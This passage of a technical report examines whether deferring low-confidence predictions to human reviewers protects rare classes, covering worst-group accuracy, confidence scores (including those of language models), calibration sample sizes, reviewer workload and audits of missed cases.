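The main evidence comes from *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020). The paper uses five datasets in which a model can do well on average by relying on a clue that has no real connection with the label. In a collection of celebrity photographs, for example, blond hair is associated with being female, so a model can partly predict hair colour from gender. Each group is one combination of a label and a value of the clue, such as blond men, and the model isn't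 given group labels.

| Dataset | Label to predict | Misleading clue | Smallest group in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, photographs | Blond hair or not | Gender | Blond men, 1,387 of 162,770 |
| Waterbirds, photographs | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background | Waterbirds on land, 56 of 4,795 |
| CheXpert-device, chest X-rays | Fluid around the lung or not | Support device, such as a chest tube | Fluid but no device, 5,467 of 112,100 |
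| CivilComments, online comments | Toxic or not | Mention of Christianity | Toxic with a mention, 2,446 of 269,038 |
| MultiNLI, sentence pairs | Second sentence follows, contradicts or neither | Negation words | "Follows" with negation, 1,521 of 206,175 |

The smallest groups make up 0.7% to 4.9% of the training data, a share as small as that of many rare classes. In the first four datasets, the smallest group tended to have the lowest accuracy. In MultiNLI, the worst group was usually the "neither" pairs with negation words. These groups are unusual cases within a class rather than whole classes, so they are most like a rare presentation of a disease. The theory behind the results applies to any group, including one made up of all the cases in a rare class.

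As the system deferred more cases, average accuracy on the accepted ones rose in all five datasets, but accuracy on the worst group often didn't. In CelebA it fell, so the more confident the model was about a photograph from the worst group, the more often it was wrong. In Waterbirds, CheXpert-device and CivilComments, it rose over some ranges of the deferral rate and fell over others. According to the Stanford AI Lab's account of the work, it never gained more than 10 points until the system was deciding so few cases that the estimates became noisy.

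In MultiNLI, accuracy on the worst group rose steadily but slowly as the model deferred more cases. When it deferred half of all cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% on the worst group and from 77% to 95% on the next-worst. Deferral therefore cut the error rate by only 29% in the worst group, compared with 78% in the next-worst.

In the X-ray dataset, many images that show fluid around the lung also show a chest tube, because doctors often treat the fluid with one. A model can therefore learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. Patients with fluid but no tube are the most important to find, because doctors may not have diagnosed or treated them yet. The model tends to label their X-rays clear, often with high confidence, and deferral did little to improve its accuracy on them. The effect may be smaller in an ordinary collection, because Jones and colleagues strengthened the clue by selecting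 training X-rays so that the presence or absence of a tube matched the diagnosis in 90% of them.

### Comparison with an even-handed rule

A group's low accuracy after deferral might only reflect its low accuracy before. To separate the effect of deferral from that of the earlier accuracy, Jones and colleagues built a group-agnostic comparison. It accepts as many right predictions and as many wrong ones as the real system, but picks them at random from all the model's predictions of each kind. The share of right predictions accepted is then the same in every group, and so is the share of wrong ones.

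In the 10,000-case example, the system accepted 8,975 of the model's 9,920 correct predictions (90.5%) and 25 of its 80 incorrect ones (31.3%). The last column shows the result of applying these shares to the 70 correct and 30 incorrect predictions on the rare class.

| Rare class, 100 cases | Deferral by confidence | Group-agnostic comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred | 60 | 27.3 |
| Accepted, right | 20 | 63.3 |
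| Accepted, wrong | 20 | 9.4 |
| Selective error | 50% | 13% |

Deferral by confidence sent people more than twice as many rare cases as the comparison would have, and still let through twice as many misses. Operators can't use the comparison as a deferral rule because it requires knowing in advance which predictions are right, but an engineer with labelled test cases can calculate it for any class in a few minutes. On all five datasets, the real systems did substantially worse than the comparison on the worst group.

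It is hard for a confidence score to match the comparison when one group starts with a much higher error rate than the rest. The system first defers cases the model rates at about 50:50, and about half of these predictions are right, whatever the group. In the example, the model makes 50 errors on the common class, so deferring 20 such cases from that class would remove 10 of them, or a fifth. Removing a fifth of the rare class's 30 errors would mean deferring 12 of its 100 cases. The share of 50:50 cases would therefore have to be about 59 times as high in the rare class (12% against 0.2%). Jones and colleagues proved that, for a group whose accuracy starts above 50%, this ratio must be at least as large as the ratio between the two error rates.

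### Why accuracy can fall as the system defers more

The explanation depends on where a group's right and wrong predictions lie on the confidence scale. Jones and colleagues define a prediction's margin as its confidence if it is right, and minus its confidence if it is wrong. For two classes, they measure confidence as ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the predicted label. Confidence is 0 when p is 50%, 1 when p is about 88% and 2 when p is about 98%. A wrong prediction made with 98% probability has a margin of about −2.

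With a threshold of τ, the system defers every case whose margin lies between −τ and τ. Accuracy on the remaining cases is

A(τ) = P(margin ≥ τ) / [P(margin ≥ τ) + P(margin ≤ −τ)].

The theorem covers groups whose margins are distributed symmetrically around their mean and are left-log-concave, meaning the logarithm of the cumulative probability is concave up to the mean. Normal distributions meet both conditions. For such a group, raising the threshold never lowers accuracy if accuracy with no deferral is at least 50%, and never raises it if accuracy with no deferral is below 50%.

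The table shows two groups whose margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The mean margin is +1 for group A and −0.5 for group B.

| Probability needed to accept | Group A: share decided by the model | Group A: accuracy | Group B: share decided by the model | Group B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no deferral) | 100% | 84.1% | 100% | 30.9% |
| 88% | 52.3% | 95.6% | 37.5% | 17.8% |
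| 98% | 16.0% | 99.2% | 7.3% | 8.5% |

Raising the threshold improves accuracy when it removes a larger fraction of the remaining wrong predictions than of the right ones. On a normal curve, the smaller tail loses a larger fraction of its area as the threshold rises. In group B the right predictions are in the smaller tail, so raising the threshold from 50% to 88% lowers accuracy because it removes 78% of the right predictions but only 55% of the wrong ones.

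Before any cases are deferred, accuracy on a rare class is often below 50%, because a model trained on few positive cases tends to label doubtful cases negative. The logistic regression for ovarian tumours described earlier detected only 31% of malignant tumours at the usual threshold of 0.5. If its margins were roughly normally distributed, deferring the least confident cases would make it even less accurate on the malignant tumours it still classified.

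The theorem applies only to selective error. In group B, the automated miss rate still falls, from 69% to 31% and then to 7%, because the model decides fewer and fewer cases.

Starting above 50% accuracy doesn't guarantee an improvement either. The rare class in the 10,000-case example starts at 70% and falls to 50%. This can happen because its margins are asymmetric, with a long tail of confident errors. Jones and colleagues found this shape in the worst groups of Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. Both groups started above 50%, and their accuracy rose and then fell as the system deferred more cases. No theorem yet covers such cases, so an engineer should plot the rare class's margins instead of relying on the 50% rule.

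A group's accuracy can also rise, but by less than in the group-agnostic comparison. Suppose a third group makes up 1% of all cases and the rest are in group A. The small group's margins follow the same normal curve as group A's, but centred at +0.5. At the 88% threshold, the small group's accuracy rises from 69% to 82%, but it would be about 90% in that comparison. Jones and colleagues proved that this shortfall occurs at every threshold when the two groups' margins have the same log-concave shape and differ only in their average.

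### More deferrals and more confident errors

Other researchers worry that confidence thresholds defer rare groups too often. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that models are less confident about groups with few examples, so a model that defers below a threshold abstains most often on the smallest groups. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) likewise describes uncertainty as concentrated in under-represented groups. The chest X-ray queues discussed earlier fit this account, since they contained at least 38% of the collapsed lungs when the system deferred 10% of all cases.

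This is compatible with the results on confident errors. At the 88% threshold in the table, 62% of group B's cases go to review, compared with 48% of group A's, but group B's accuracy still falls. As in the 10,000-case example, many rare cases are uncertain and go to review, while many of the remaining errors are confident.

*The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) reports both effects in one experiment. The experiment used models such as OpenAI's CLIP, which classify an image by comparing it with written descriptions of each class, and applied one threshold to all groups, with a target acceptance rate of 80%. On Waterbirds, CLIP's acceptance rate for the most-deferred group was 13.3 percentage points below the overall rate. In the group with the highest selective error, which may be a different group, 28.1% of the accepted predictions were wrong, against 22.7% under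 the group-agnostic comparison.

On Waterbirds, the excess error appeared in five of the six combinations of model and prompt. It didn't appear on NICO++, which has photographs of 60 kinds of object in six settings. NICO++ may not contain a clue as misleading as the backgrounds in Waterbirds. If so, the result would fit Jones and colleagues' view that such clues make the problem worse.

A high deferral rate for the rare class is therefore poor evidence that a system protects it.

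### Training for the worst group

Jones and colleagues' most successful remedy was group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which trains a model to minimise the loss of the worst-served group. Models trained this way had similar accuracy on every group before any deferral. When the system deferred by confidence, accuracy on the worst group rose consistently, at about the same rate as in the group-agnostic comparison, although small gaps remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device.

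The training aims only to make the groups' losses similar, but it also made their margin distributions much more alike, which explains why deferral then worked. Accuracy on two MultiNLI groups still dropped when the system accepted about a fifth of all cases and less than 1% of the cases in those groups. Jones and colleagues read the 20 most confident predictions in these groups and found that 17 had the wrong label in the dataset, so many of the apparent errors were probably correct answers.

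Group DRO requires a group label for every training case. When the group is an entire rare class, the class labels already provide this, and training of this kind did well in the later tests on long-tailed images. Protecting patients with fluid but no chest tube is much harder. Someone would have to suspect that the model relies on tubes, then record whether each of 112,100 X-rays shows one. The method can't help a group that nobody has thought of. Like other kinds of reweighting, it may also produce probabilities that need recalibrating.

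### Other confidence signals

Jones and colleagues also measured confidence with Monte Carlo dropout instead of the highest class probability, and it did not separate errors from correct answers more reliably on the worst groups. Monte Carlo dropout runs the model several times with random parts switched off and treats a prediction as confident if its probability hardly changes. With ten runs per case, the patterns on the worst groups were the same and the results were slightly worse. Accuracy on the worst group fell further on Waterbirds and improved much less on the chest X-rays than with the highest class probability. This is presumably because a model that has learned to rely on chest tubes still relies on them when a tenth of its final layer is switched off.

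Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained models, have a similar weakness if all the models learn the same clue. The cervical-cell study, which favoured averaging two networks, provides little evidence about a rare class because most of its images were abnormal.

Sahoo and colleagues compared two confidence scores group by group. Both are calculated from logits, the raw values a model gives each class before converting them to probabilities. The first score is the gap between the two highest logits. When there are two classes, it ranks cases exactly as the highest probability does. The second score is the highest logit itself. The two scores can rank the same images differently. If one image has logits of 30 and 28 and another has 25 and 21, the second image ranks as more confident by the gap, but the first does by the highest logit.

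On Waterbirds, changing the background behind the same bird changed the gap, so a large gap partly reflects how well the bird matches its surroundings. Switching from the gap to the highest logit cut CLIP's shortfall in acceptance from 13.3 points to 4.2 and removed the excess error on the worst group, but raised the overall error rate by 2.3 points. On NICO++, the same switch raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points. For CLIP on that dataset, the switch was no better than adding random noise to the gap, which also evens out acceptance rates by making the score less informative. Neither score was better on both datasets, so an operator has to test them on the classes that matter.

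Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, approach the problem through the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which also identified the best regions for class-specific error limits. The ideal score for a case x is the likelihood ratio

s(x) = p_c(x) / p_w(x),

where p_c and p_w describe how common such cases are among the model's right and wrong predictions. For any given share of right predictions accepted, no other score accepts fewer wrong ones. Heng and Soh estimate the ratio by measuring whether a new case lies closer to training cases that the model got right or to those it got wrong. They then add the gap between the two highest logits.

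They also tested detectors of unfamiliar inputs, which measure only how far a case lies from the training data. The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve as a percentage (lower is better), averaged over the image collection ImageNet and altered versions of it, such as sketches.

| Confidence signal | CLIP | EVA, a model trained on labelled images |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 8.4% | 5.4% |
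| Gap between the two highest logits | 5.7% | 4.1% |
| Unfamiliarity: distance from class averages | 11.3% | 5.6% |
| Unfamiliarity: distance from nearest training cases | 9.8% | 5.6% |
| Likelihood ratio from class averages, plus gap | 5.1% | 3.9% |
| Likelihood ratio from nearest cases, plus gap | 5.0% | 4.0% |

The likelihood ratios did best and the detectors of unfamiliar inputs did worst, but Heng and Soh's main comparisons pool all the classes, and there are reasons to doubt that the gains would carry over to a rare one. The most harmful rare cases look familiar, such as an untreated patient's X-ray that resembles a healthy patient's, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs would probably accept them. Estimating the ratio also requires examples of the model's mistakes. When Heng and Soh used only 1% of the labelled images, roughly ten per class, the area on ImageNet rose from 4.1% to 10.5%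 for the class-average version but only from 4.0% to 4.6% for the nearest-case version, which therefore looks safer when examples are few.

Even a rule based on a perfect likelihood ratio would accept some rare cases that the model gets wrong. Suppose the model can't tell 1,000 scans apart and labels them all healthy, but 10 of them show cancer. The model is correct on 99% of the scans, so the ratio is high for every scan, including the 10 cancers. The cost-based rule in the running example would send all 1,000 to a human.

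*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* distinguishes two such causes. Ranking error occurs when the score puts cases in the wrong order, and Bayes noise is uncertainty that no model could remove. A better confidence signal can reduce ranking error, which is probably the main problem with the X-rays that lack a tube. The 10 cancers among identical scans are Bayes noise, and the operator can reach them only by sending more cases to review or collecting more information about each patient.

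The per-class results so far, including the earlier comparison of ten deferral rules on retinal photographs, suggest that the choice of signal matters but doesn't solve the problem.

### Language models as classifiers

A large language model can classify text without special training. The operator can get a confidence score from it in two main ways, by prompting it for one or by reading the probabilities it assigns to the words of the label (token probabilities).

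Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, compared these approaches on eleven models and five datasets with between 3 and 151 labels. They measured how often a right answer got a higher confidence score than a wrong one, where guessing would give 0.5. Scores based on token probabilities reached 0.74 to 0.77, while stated confidence and the share of repeated runs that gave the same answer scored 0.57 to 0.66. Asking the model to choose a phrase such as "very confident" gave the lowest average calibration error, so a team that picked its signal by calibration alone would get one that is worse at finding errors. These results pool all labels, so they don't show whether errors on rare labels get lower confidence scores than right answers do.

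Henning, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) separated labels by frequency in *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack*. They asked Llama 3.3 to assign news articles to any of 103 topics. For each topic, they measured calibration by giving equal total weight to the articles the model assigned to it and those it didn't. The table gives the average calibration error in percentage points. Rare topics had fewer than 100 training examples and frequent ones at least 1,000.

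| Confidence signal | Frequent topics | Medium topics | Rare topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, no examples in the prompt | 15.0 | 20.7 | 27.8 |
| Token probability, no examples | 16.0 | 20.2 | 28.2 |
| Stated, with similar labelled articles in the prompt | 4.4 | 6.5 | 9.1 |
| Token probability, with similar articles | 4.4 | 7.3 | 9.2 |

Both signals had nearly twice as much calibration error on rare topics as on frequent ones. Adding similar labelled articles to the prompt cut the error by about two-thirds for every kind of topic, but it was still largest for rare ones. The figures for rare topics are rough, because each had only about four articles in the evaluation set. Low confidence could still find mistakes despite a large calibration error, because a model can be far too confident throughout and still be less confident when it is wrong.

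Finding similar examples is also harder when labels are very rare. Henning and colleagues tried the same search on hospital notes with 8,930 possible diagnosis and procedure codes. Averaged over codes, the retrieved notes supplied the right code 8% of the time, compared with about 88% for news topics. This was mainly because the search did badly on rare codes.

Stated confidence has a more basic problem when a text can have several labels. Henning and colleagues asked the model how sure it was of each label it had assigned. If the model overlooks a rare diagnosis, it is never asked about that diagnosis, so no low score triggers a review. Token probabilities may not solve this. *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* (2025) found that models choose labels one at a time and put nearly all the probability on the next one, so their confidence in a label is hard to interpret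 until they have produced it. An operator worried about a particular rare diagnosis could instead ask the model about it directly for every note.

Stated confidence is also too coarse for the thresholds that rare classes need. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that Qwen3-32B used only eight confidence values when it judged whether film reviews were positive. More than half of these confidence scores were exactly 95%, and the highest was 98%. At the costs in the running example, the system clears a case only if the chance of the rare class is below 0.5%, so it would send every case to a person if the model's confidence never exceeded 98%.

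Merdjanovska and colleagues reduced the problem by weighting each digit the model might have written by its probability, which increased the number of different confidence values from eight to at least 630. The system could then reach 98% accuracy on the film reviews by deferring 28% of them instead of 40%. The finer scale lets an operator choose a threshold more precisely, but the study measured only average accuracy on fairly balanced classes. These experiments also used models well behind the strongest ones of late 2026, whose confidence on rare labels could be better or worse.

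## Are there enough rare examples and enough reviewers?

Even with a good confidence score, a hospital may have too few confirmed rare cases to set and test its thresholds, and too few reviewers to read the scans it defers.

### How many rare cases a limit needs

A conformal threshold for one class needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration cases from that class, where α is the error limit. That is 9 cases for a limit of 10% and 99 for a limit of 1%.

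Meeting this minimum doesn't make the limit dependable because the guarantee is only an average over possible calibration sets, as *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) also notes. Ding and colleagues calculated in 2023 that with ten calibration cases and a 90% target, coverage of the class has about an 11% chance of being below 80%. The table extends the calculation to other sample sizes, with a limit of 10%.

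| Rare calibration cases | Chance that the sets omit the rare label for more than 20% of rare cases | Labelled cases needed at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 13% | 900 |
| 19 | 8% | 1,900 |
| 49 | 2% | 4,900 |
| 99 | 0.3% | 9,900 |

For a limit of 1%, the minimum of 99 rare cases leaves a 14% chance that the true rate is above 2%.

*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guarantee about the single predictor that an engineer ends up with. The simplest way to get such a guarantee for a rare class is to set the threshold at the highest of the n rare calibration scores. The chance that the prediction sets omit the rare label for more than 10% of rare cases is then at most 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n reaches 29. For a limit of 1%, n has to reach 299. An operator who wants 95% confidence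 in the limit therefore needs about three times the minimum number of rare examples.

The same arithmetic applies to testing a finished system. If the automated miss rate were 1%, a test on 299 rare cases would show no misses only 5% of the time, so a result with no misses is good evidence that the rate is lower. Finding 300 rare cases at a prevalence of 1% means labelling about 30,000 cases. If the test shows one miss, equally strong evidence requires 473 rare cases, and with two misses it requires 628. Even a system with a true miss rate of 0.5% would fail the 299-case test, by missing at least one case, 78% of the time.

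A hospital could avoid most of the labelling by testing on confirmed cancers from its archive. But the archive contains only cancers that somebody found, so it probably has too few of the subtle ones that models and reviewers both miss.

### How many reviews a limit needs

Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, tested class-specific thresholds on 15 datasets, including card fraud, truck failures and thyroid disease. The rare class made up between 0.17% and 30% of cases. On each dataset, they ran every combination of seven kinds of model and three calibration settings ten times, for 3,150 runs. The conformal methods had a target coverage of 90%, and the researchers weighted a miss ten times as heavily as a false alarm.

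| Method | Rare-class set coverage | Cases deferred | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One probability threshold, no deferral | 80.0% | 0% | 0.340 |
| Pooled conformal threshold | 30.5% | 12.5% | 0.413 |
| Separate conformal threshold for each class | 92.2% | 38.3% | 0.143 |
| Cost-controlled version | 97.7% | 71.9% | 0.021 |

Separate thresholds solved the coverage problem, which was severe on some datasets. With a pooled threshold and gradient-boosted models, the prediction sets included the right label for fewer than 1% of truck failures. But part of the improvement comes from deferring more cases. A set that contains both labels counts as covering the rare class, and the system defers that case, so a system that deferred everything would have 100% coverage.

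Suppose a bank handles 10,000 payments a day and each analyst can review 200. At these deferral rates, it would need at least seven analysts with the pooled threshold, 20 with separate thresholds and 36 with the cost-controlled version. If staff are short, Singh and colleagues suggest loosening the error limit until reviewers can handle all the deferred cases. The limit would then depend on staffing, which defeats the purpose of promising one.

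They also derive the highest review cost at which deferral pays. Let π be the prevalence of the rare class and r the share of cases deferred. The cost of the model's own errors, per case, is

E = (1 − π) × C_FP × false alarm rate + π × C_FN × automated miss rate.

A single threshold costs E_single, while a system with deferral costs E_defer + r × C_rev if reviewers are always right. The two are equal when

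C_rev = (E_single − E_defer) / r.

The break-even cost is therefore the saving in errors divided by the share of cases that someone has to review.

The costs in the table appear to leave out reviews. The cost-controlled version defers 71.9% of cases at a total cost of 0.021 per case. If that total included reviews, each review would cost less than 0.03, but the lowest positive review cost in the experiments was 0.5. If the table counts only errors, separate thresholds break even with the single threshold when a review costs (0.340 − 0.143) / 0.383, or about 0.51 of a false alarm, and the cost-controlled version breaks even at 0.44. With reviews at 0.5, separate thresholds would cost about 0.33 per case in total, barely less than the single threshold's 0.340, and the cost-controlled version would cost 0.38.

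In the text, Singh and colleagues give a more favourable comparison at that review cost, with 0.313 for the cost-controlled version and 0.510 for the single threshold, a saving of 38.6%. But the table puts the single threshold at 0.340, and its cost shouldn't change with the review cost because it never defers. Against 0.340, the saving would be 8%. The figures may come from different sets of runs.

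They also report that the break-even cost rises from 0.82 to 4.35 as the cost of a miss rises from 5 to 50. A review that costs more than a false alarm can't be worthwhile here, because the operator could instead raise an alarm on every deferred case, at a cost of at most 1 each. The break-even cost of 4.35 therefore suggests that the single threshold in the comparison was badly set.

The text also contradicts the tables on isotonic calibration. According to the text, it reduced deferrals by 6.8 percentage points for random forests, but in the table for tree ensembles of that kind, deferrals rose from 26.2% to 41.3%. The table is more plausible, because isotonic regression gives many cases exactly the same probability, and a threshold that falls on such a tie has to include all the tied cases. That would enlarge the sets and raise coverage, which did rise from 90.6% to 94.0%.

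Some of the datasets are also too small to test a limit properly. The oil-spill data contain about 50 spills, so a 20% calibration split would have about ten. Frauds make up a much smaller share of the fraud data, but there are nearly 500 of them, so the same split would have about 100. Singh and colleagues recommend smoothing the scores or pooling similar classes when there are fewer than 50 calibration cases from the rare class, but with only two classes there is no similar class to pool with.

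### Identifying 1,081 plant species

The shortage is worse when there are many rare classes. In 2025, Ding and colleagues tested their methods for long-tailed data on Pl@ntNet-300K, a collection of plant photographs covering 1,081 species. After they split the data, 105 species had no calibration images. The table gives results for a marginal coverage target of 90%.

| Method | Average labels per set | Species with coverage below 50% | Macro-coverage (average over species) |
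|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled threshold | 1.57 | 421 | 52.5% |
| Separate threshold for each species | 780 | 0 | 97.6% |
| Prevalence-adjusted scores | 2.57 | 180 | 75.5% |
| Interpolated thresholds, close to separate | 7.58 | 106 | 85.6% |

A botanist who spent five seconds on each name would need 65 minutes to check a set of 780 names, but only 13 seconds to check a prevalence-adjusted set of average size. The larger set also gives little information about the photograph, because most species have too few calibration images for a finite threshold.

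Ding and colleagues simulated two kinds of reviewer: an expert who always recognises the right name if it is in the set, and a guesser who picks a name from the set at random. The sets of 780 names worked well for the expert and were useless to the guesser. Prevalence-adjusted sets worked about as well as pooled ones for both reviewers, and accuracy was more even across species. Neither simulated reviewer gets tired or gives up halfway down a list, so the results overstate how well the long sets would work with real reviewers.

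Showing reviewers one more name per photograph adds little work and reduces the number of badly covered species from 421 to 180. Giving extra weight to the 33 species at risk of extinction raised their coverage further, with slightly larger sets and no visible loss for other species. But neither measure helps when the model was trained on very few images of a species. The collection has four images of *Abeliophyllum distichum*, an endangered shrub, and its name was missing from both the pooled and the prevalence-adjusted sets when it was the right answer. The coverage figures for individual species are also only rough estimates, since 69% of the species had fewer than ten test images.

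### Who gets a reviewer when there aren't enough

When the number of reviews is fixed, the operator should rank cases by how much a review would reduce the expected loss. This reduction is the expected loss from the model's lower-loss decision minus the expected loss from the reviewer's mistakes. A common alternative, the baseline in *PairAudit* (2026), is to review the least confident predictions first until the budget runs out.

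Suppose a clinic has three groups of patients, a miss costs 100 and a false alarm costs 1. The last two columns give the average saving from reviewing one patient, ignoring the cost of the review and reviewers' false alarms.

| Risk of cancer | Patients | Cancers | Decision without review | Saving, perfect reviewers | Saving, reviewers who miss 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 3,000 | 21 | Clear | 0.70 | 0.49 |
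| 3% | 1,000 | 30 | Raise alarm | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| 20% | 500 | 100 | Raise alarm | 0.80 | −5.20 |

With perfect reviewers and room for 1,000 reviews, the clinic should review the patients with a 3% risk. It sends those with a 20% risk straight to a follow-up test, which results in 400 false alarms. It clears the 3,000 patients with the lowest risk and misses 21 cancers. If the clinic instead reviewed the least confident predictions first, it would use 500 reviews on the patients with a 20% risk and the other 500 on half of those with a 3% risk. It would miss 36 cancers if the model labelled all the remaining patients healthy, its most probable answer for them.

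The best order for reviewing patients reverses if reviewers miss 30% of cancers, as the radiologists did in the mammography study. Reviewing patients with a 20% risk then does more harm than raising the alarm automatically, so the reviews should go to patients whom the model would otherwise clear. However good the reviewers are, some patients in the lowest-risk group go unreviewed when the queue is full, although reviewing all of them would be worthwhile at a review cost of 0.5 if the reviewers were perfect.

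When a case arrives also matters. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook's 2023 figures of about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts a month for each reviewer. They argue that fixed thresholds overload reviewers at busy times and underuse them at quiet ones. Their rule sends a post to review if the expected loss from leaving it to the model outweighs the delay that reviewing it would cause, which is estimated from the number of similar posts already waiting.

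In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) calculated the best rule for when a language model should defer to experts who review answers from a queue. The system defers an answer if its chance of being right is below a threshold, and the threshold falls as the queue fills. In their main experiments, the penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 for each step of waiting, and the experts finished a review in 35% of time steps. With these figures, the threshold is never higher than about 69%, even when the queue is empty. When the queue reaches its limit of eight, the system accepts every answer.

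This lowers the average loss, but two patients with identical scans can get different treatment because one came in on a busy day. It also counts all wrong answers equally. A clinic would have to give more weight to a missed cancer, or doubtful but harmless cases could take review slots from the patients who most need them.

### Misses among accepted cases

If the model clears a patient who has cancer, the clinic may not learn of the mistake for years. Labels from deferred cases don't reveal these misses. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) proves the equivalent result for search systems, where labels on the items a search returns provide no guarantee about the relevant items it leaves out.

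The proof that an audit needs many labels relies on the fact that if the unreviewed cases contain m misses and an auditor happens to open none of them, the auditor sees the same labels as if there were no misses. In the 10,000-case example, the model decides 9,000 cases. To be 95% confident that fewer than 20 of those are misses, an auditor would need to check about 1,250 randomly chosen cases and find no misses. Being 95% confident that there are no misses at all would take 8,550 such cases.

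The problem gets worse when misses are rarer. Suppose a clinic automatically clears 100,000 scans, 50 of which show cancer, a rate of 0.05%. If the clinic saw 1,000 cancers in all, its automated miss rate is 5%. A random audit of 2,000 cleared scans finds one miss on average and none 37% of the time. Finding exactly one miss is consistent with anything from about one to 280 misses among all the cleared scans, so the automated miss rate could be 0.1% or 28%. According to *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a random audit needs θ(1 − θ)/τ² labels to measure a rate θ with a standard error of τ. Measuring a rate of 0.05% with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points would take about 50,000 labels.

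Sampling by score can help. The auditor divides the cleared scans into bands by predicted risk, samples more heavily from the riskier bands and weights the results by the size of each band. In the table, the riskiest 10% of scans form one band and the rest form another. The standard error is for the estimated total number of misses, and the true total is 50.

| Where the 50 misses are | Audit of 2,000 scans | Misses found on average | Standard error of the estimated total |
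|---|---|---|---|
| 40 in the riskier band | Random | 1.0 | 50 |
| 40 in the riskier band | 1,000 from each band | 4.1 | 36 |
| Spread evenly over all scans | Random | 1.0 | 50 |
| Spread evenly over all scans | 1,000 from each band | 1.0 | 64 |

If the misses are mostly low-confidence cases, sampling by score finds four times as many of them as random sampling does, and gives about the same precision as a random audit twice the size. In a simulation with imbalanced classes, *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) drew 60 cases from each of ten score bands, and the variance of the estimated recall was just over a third of what random sampling gave.

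But the last row of the table shows that sampling by score does worse than a random audit when the misses are spread evenly, and the X-ray results described earlier suggest that confident misses are common in some collections. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) recommends bands partly because they protect against unreliable scores. They do so only if the auditor samples a reasonable number of cases from every band, including the ones where the model is most confident.

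An auditor can also start with the labels that matter most. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) checks wildlife records from Kenya that feed into a biodiversity score, which can affect payments to landowners. Its method picks records with doubtful labels whose correction would change the score most. This reduced the number of expert checks needed, and the method's error bounds remain valid no matter when the auditor stops.

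All these calculations assume that auditors recognise a missed cancer when they see one, but the prevalence effect makes them more likely to overlook it when only 0.05% of the cleared scans show cancer. If auditors overlook 30% of the cancers in the scans they check, the audit will underestimate the number of missed cancers by 30% on average, whatever the size of the audit. Outcomes such as cancer registrations or customers' fraud reports are a useful check, although they arrive late.

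A system that learns only from deferred cases can also be left with a wrong estimate of its own accuracy. Saketos and colleagues tested a method that uses expert reviews to estimate accuracy at each confidence level. A few lucky answers can make the estimate for a level too high. The method then stops deferring cases at that level, so it gets no more labels to correct the estimate. Their own method avoids this by assuming the lowest accuracy consistent with the reviews so far, so it keeps deferring until it has enough evidence.

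They tested it on medical exam questions, using agreement between 20 generated answers as the confidence score. When all 20 answers agreed, a small Qwen model was right only 79% of the time, and an even smaller one 68%. A rule that treated the agreement rate as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best version of their method. But they assume that accuracy at each confidence level never changes. Once the method starts accepting answers at a given level, it would get no labels there to show that the model had become worse.

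### Monitoring when the data change

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) combines easily computed warning signs with a small number of labels to detect changes in the data after launch. The system compares recent inputs, the model's uncertainty and its calibration with a reference period. It also requests labels for a random sample of recent cases and calculates an upper bound on the current error rate, which is the sample's error rate plus a margin that shrinks as the sample grows. If the bound is above the limit, the system hands cases to people and may return to an older model or retrain the current one. In tests on tissue images from different hospitals and two other data streams, the system almost never exceeded the error limit without switching to this fallback.

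The bound covers the overall error rate, so a failure on a rare class could go unnoticed. If a class makes up 1% of cases, a model that suddenly missed all of them would raise the overall error rate by at most one percentage point. If the limit was 5% and the rate had been 2%, the alarm might never sound. The method can give separate guarantees for groups that it samples separately, such as patients at each hospital, but it can't sample patients with cancer separately because nobody knows who they are until someone has labelled the scans.

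An operator who wants 95% confidence that the current miss rate is below 10% needs at least 29 rare cases without a miss in each monitoring period. At a prevalence of 1%, this requires labeling about 2,900 randomly chosen cases per period, and more if the operator checks the results continuously. A large bank might manage this in a month, but a small clinic would have to use longer periods, during which a new fault could go unnoticed.

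Labels from deferred cases take less effort to collect but can bias the conformal thresholds. Singh and colleagues suggest updating these thresholds as newly confirmed cases accumulate. If most of the new cases come from the review queue, they include a higher share of doubtful cases than the rare class as a whole, so the coverage guarantee fails. An operator can correct for this by auditing a random sample of accepted cases and giving each audited case more weight.

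Finally, handing every case to people requires enough reviewers. If a clinic handles 10,000 scans a day and its staff can review 1,000, shutting down the model leaves 9,000 scans waiting after the first day. The clinic needs to decide in advance whose scans to review first and check whether it has an older model to fall back on.

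## Does deferral find more rare cases in practice?

Breast screening offers the best test of whether deferral finds more rare cases. Radiologists find cancer in only five to eight of every 1,000 women they screen, and many of the cancers they miss are diagnosed within a few years. In many European programmes two radiologists read every mammogram, so software that picks out the easy mammograms could save a lot of work.

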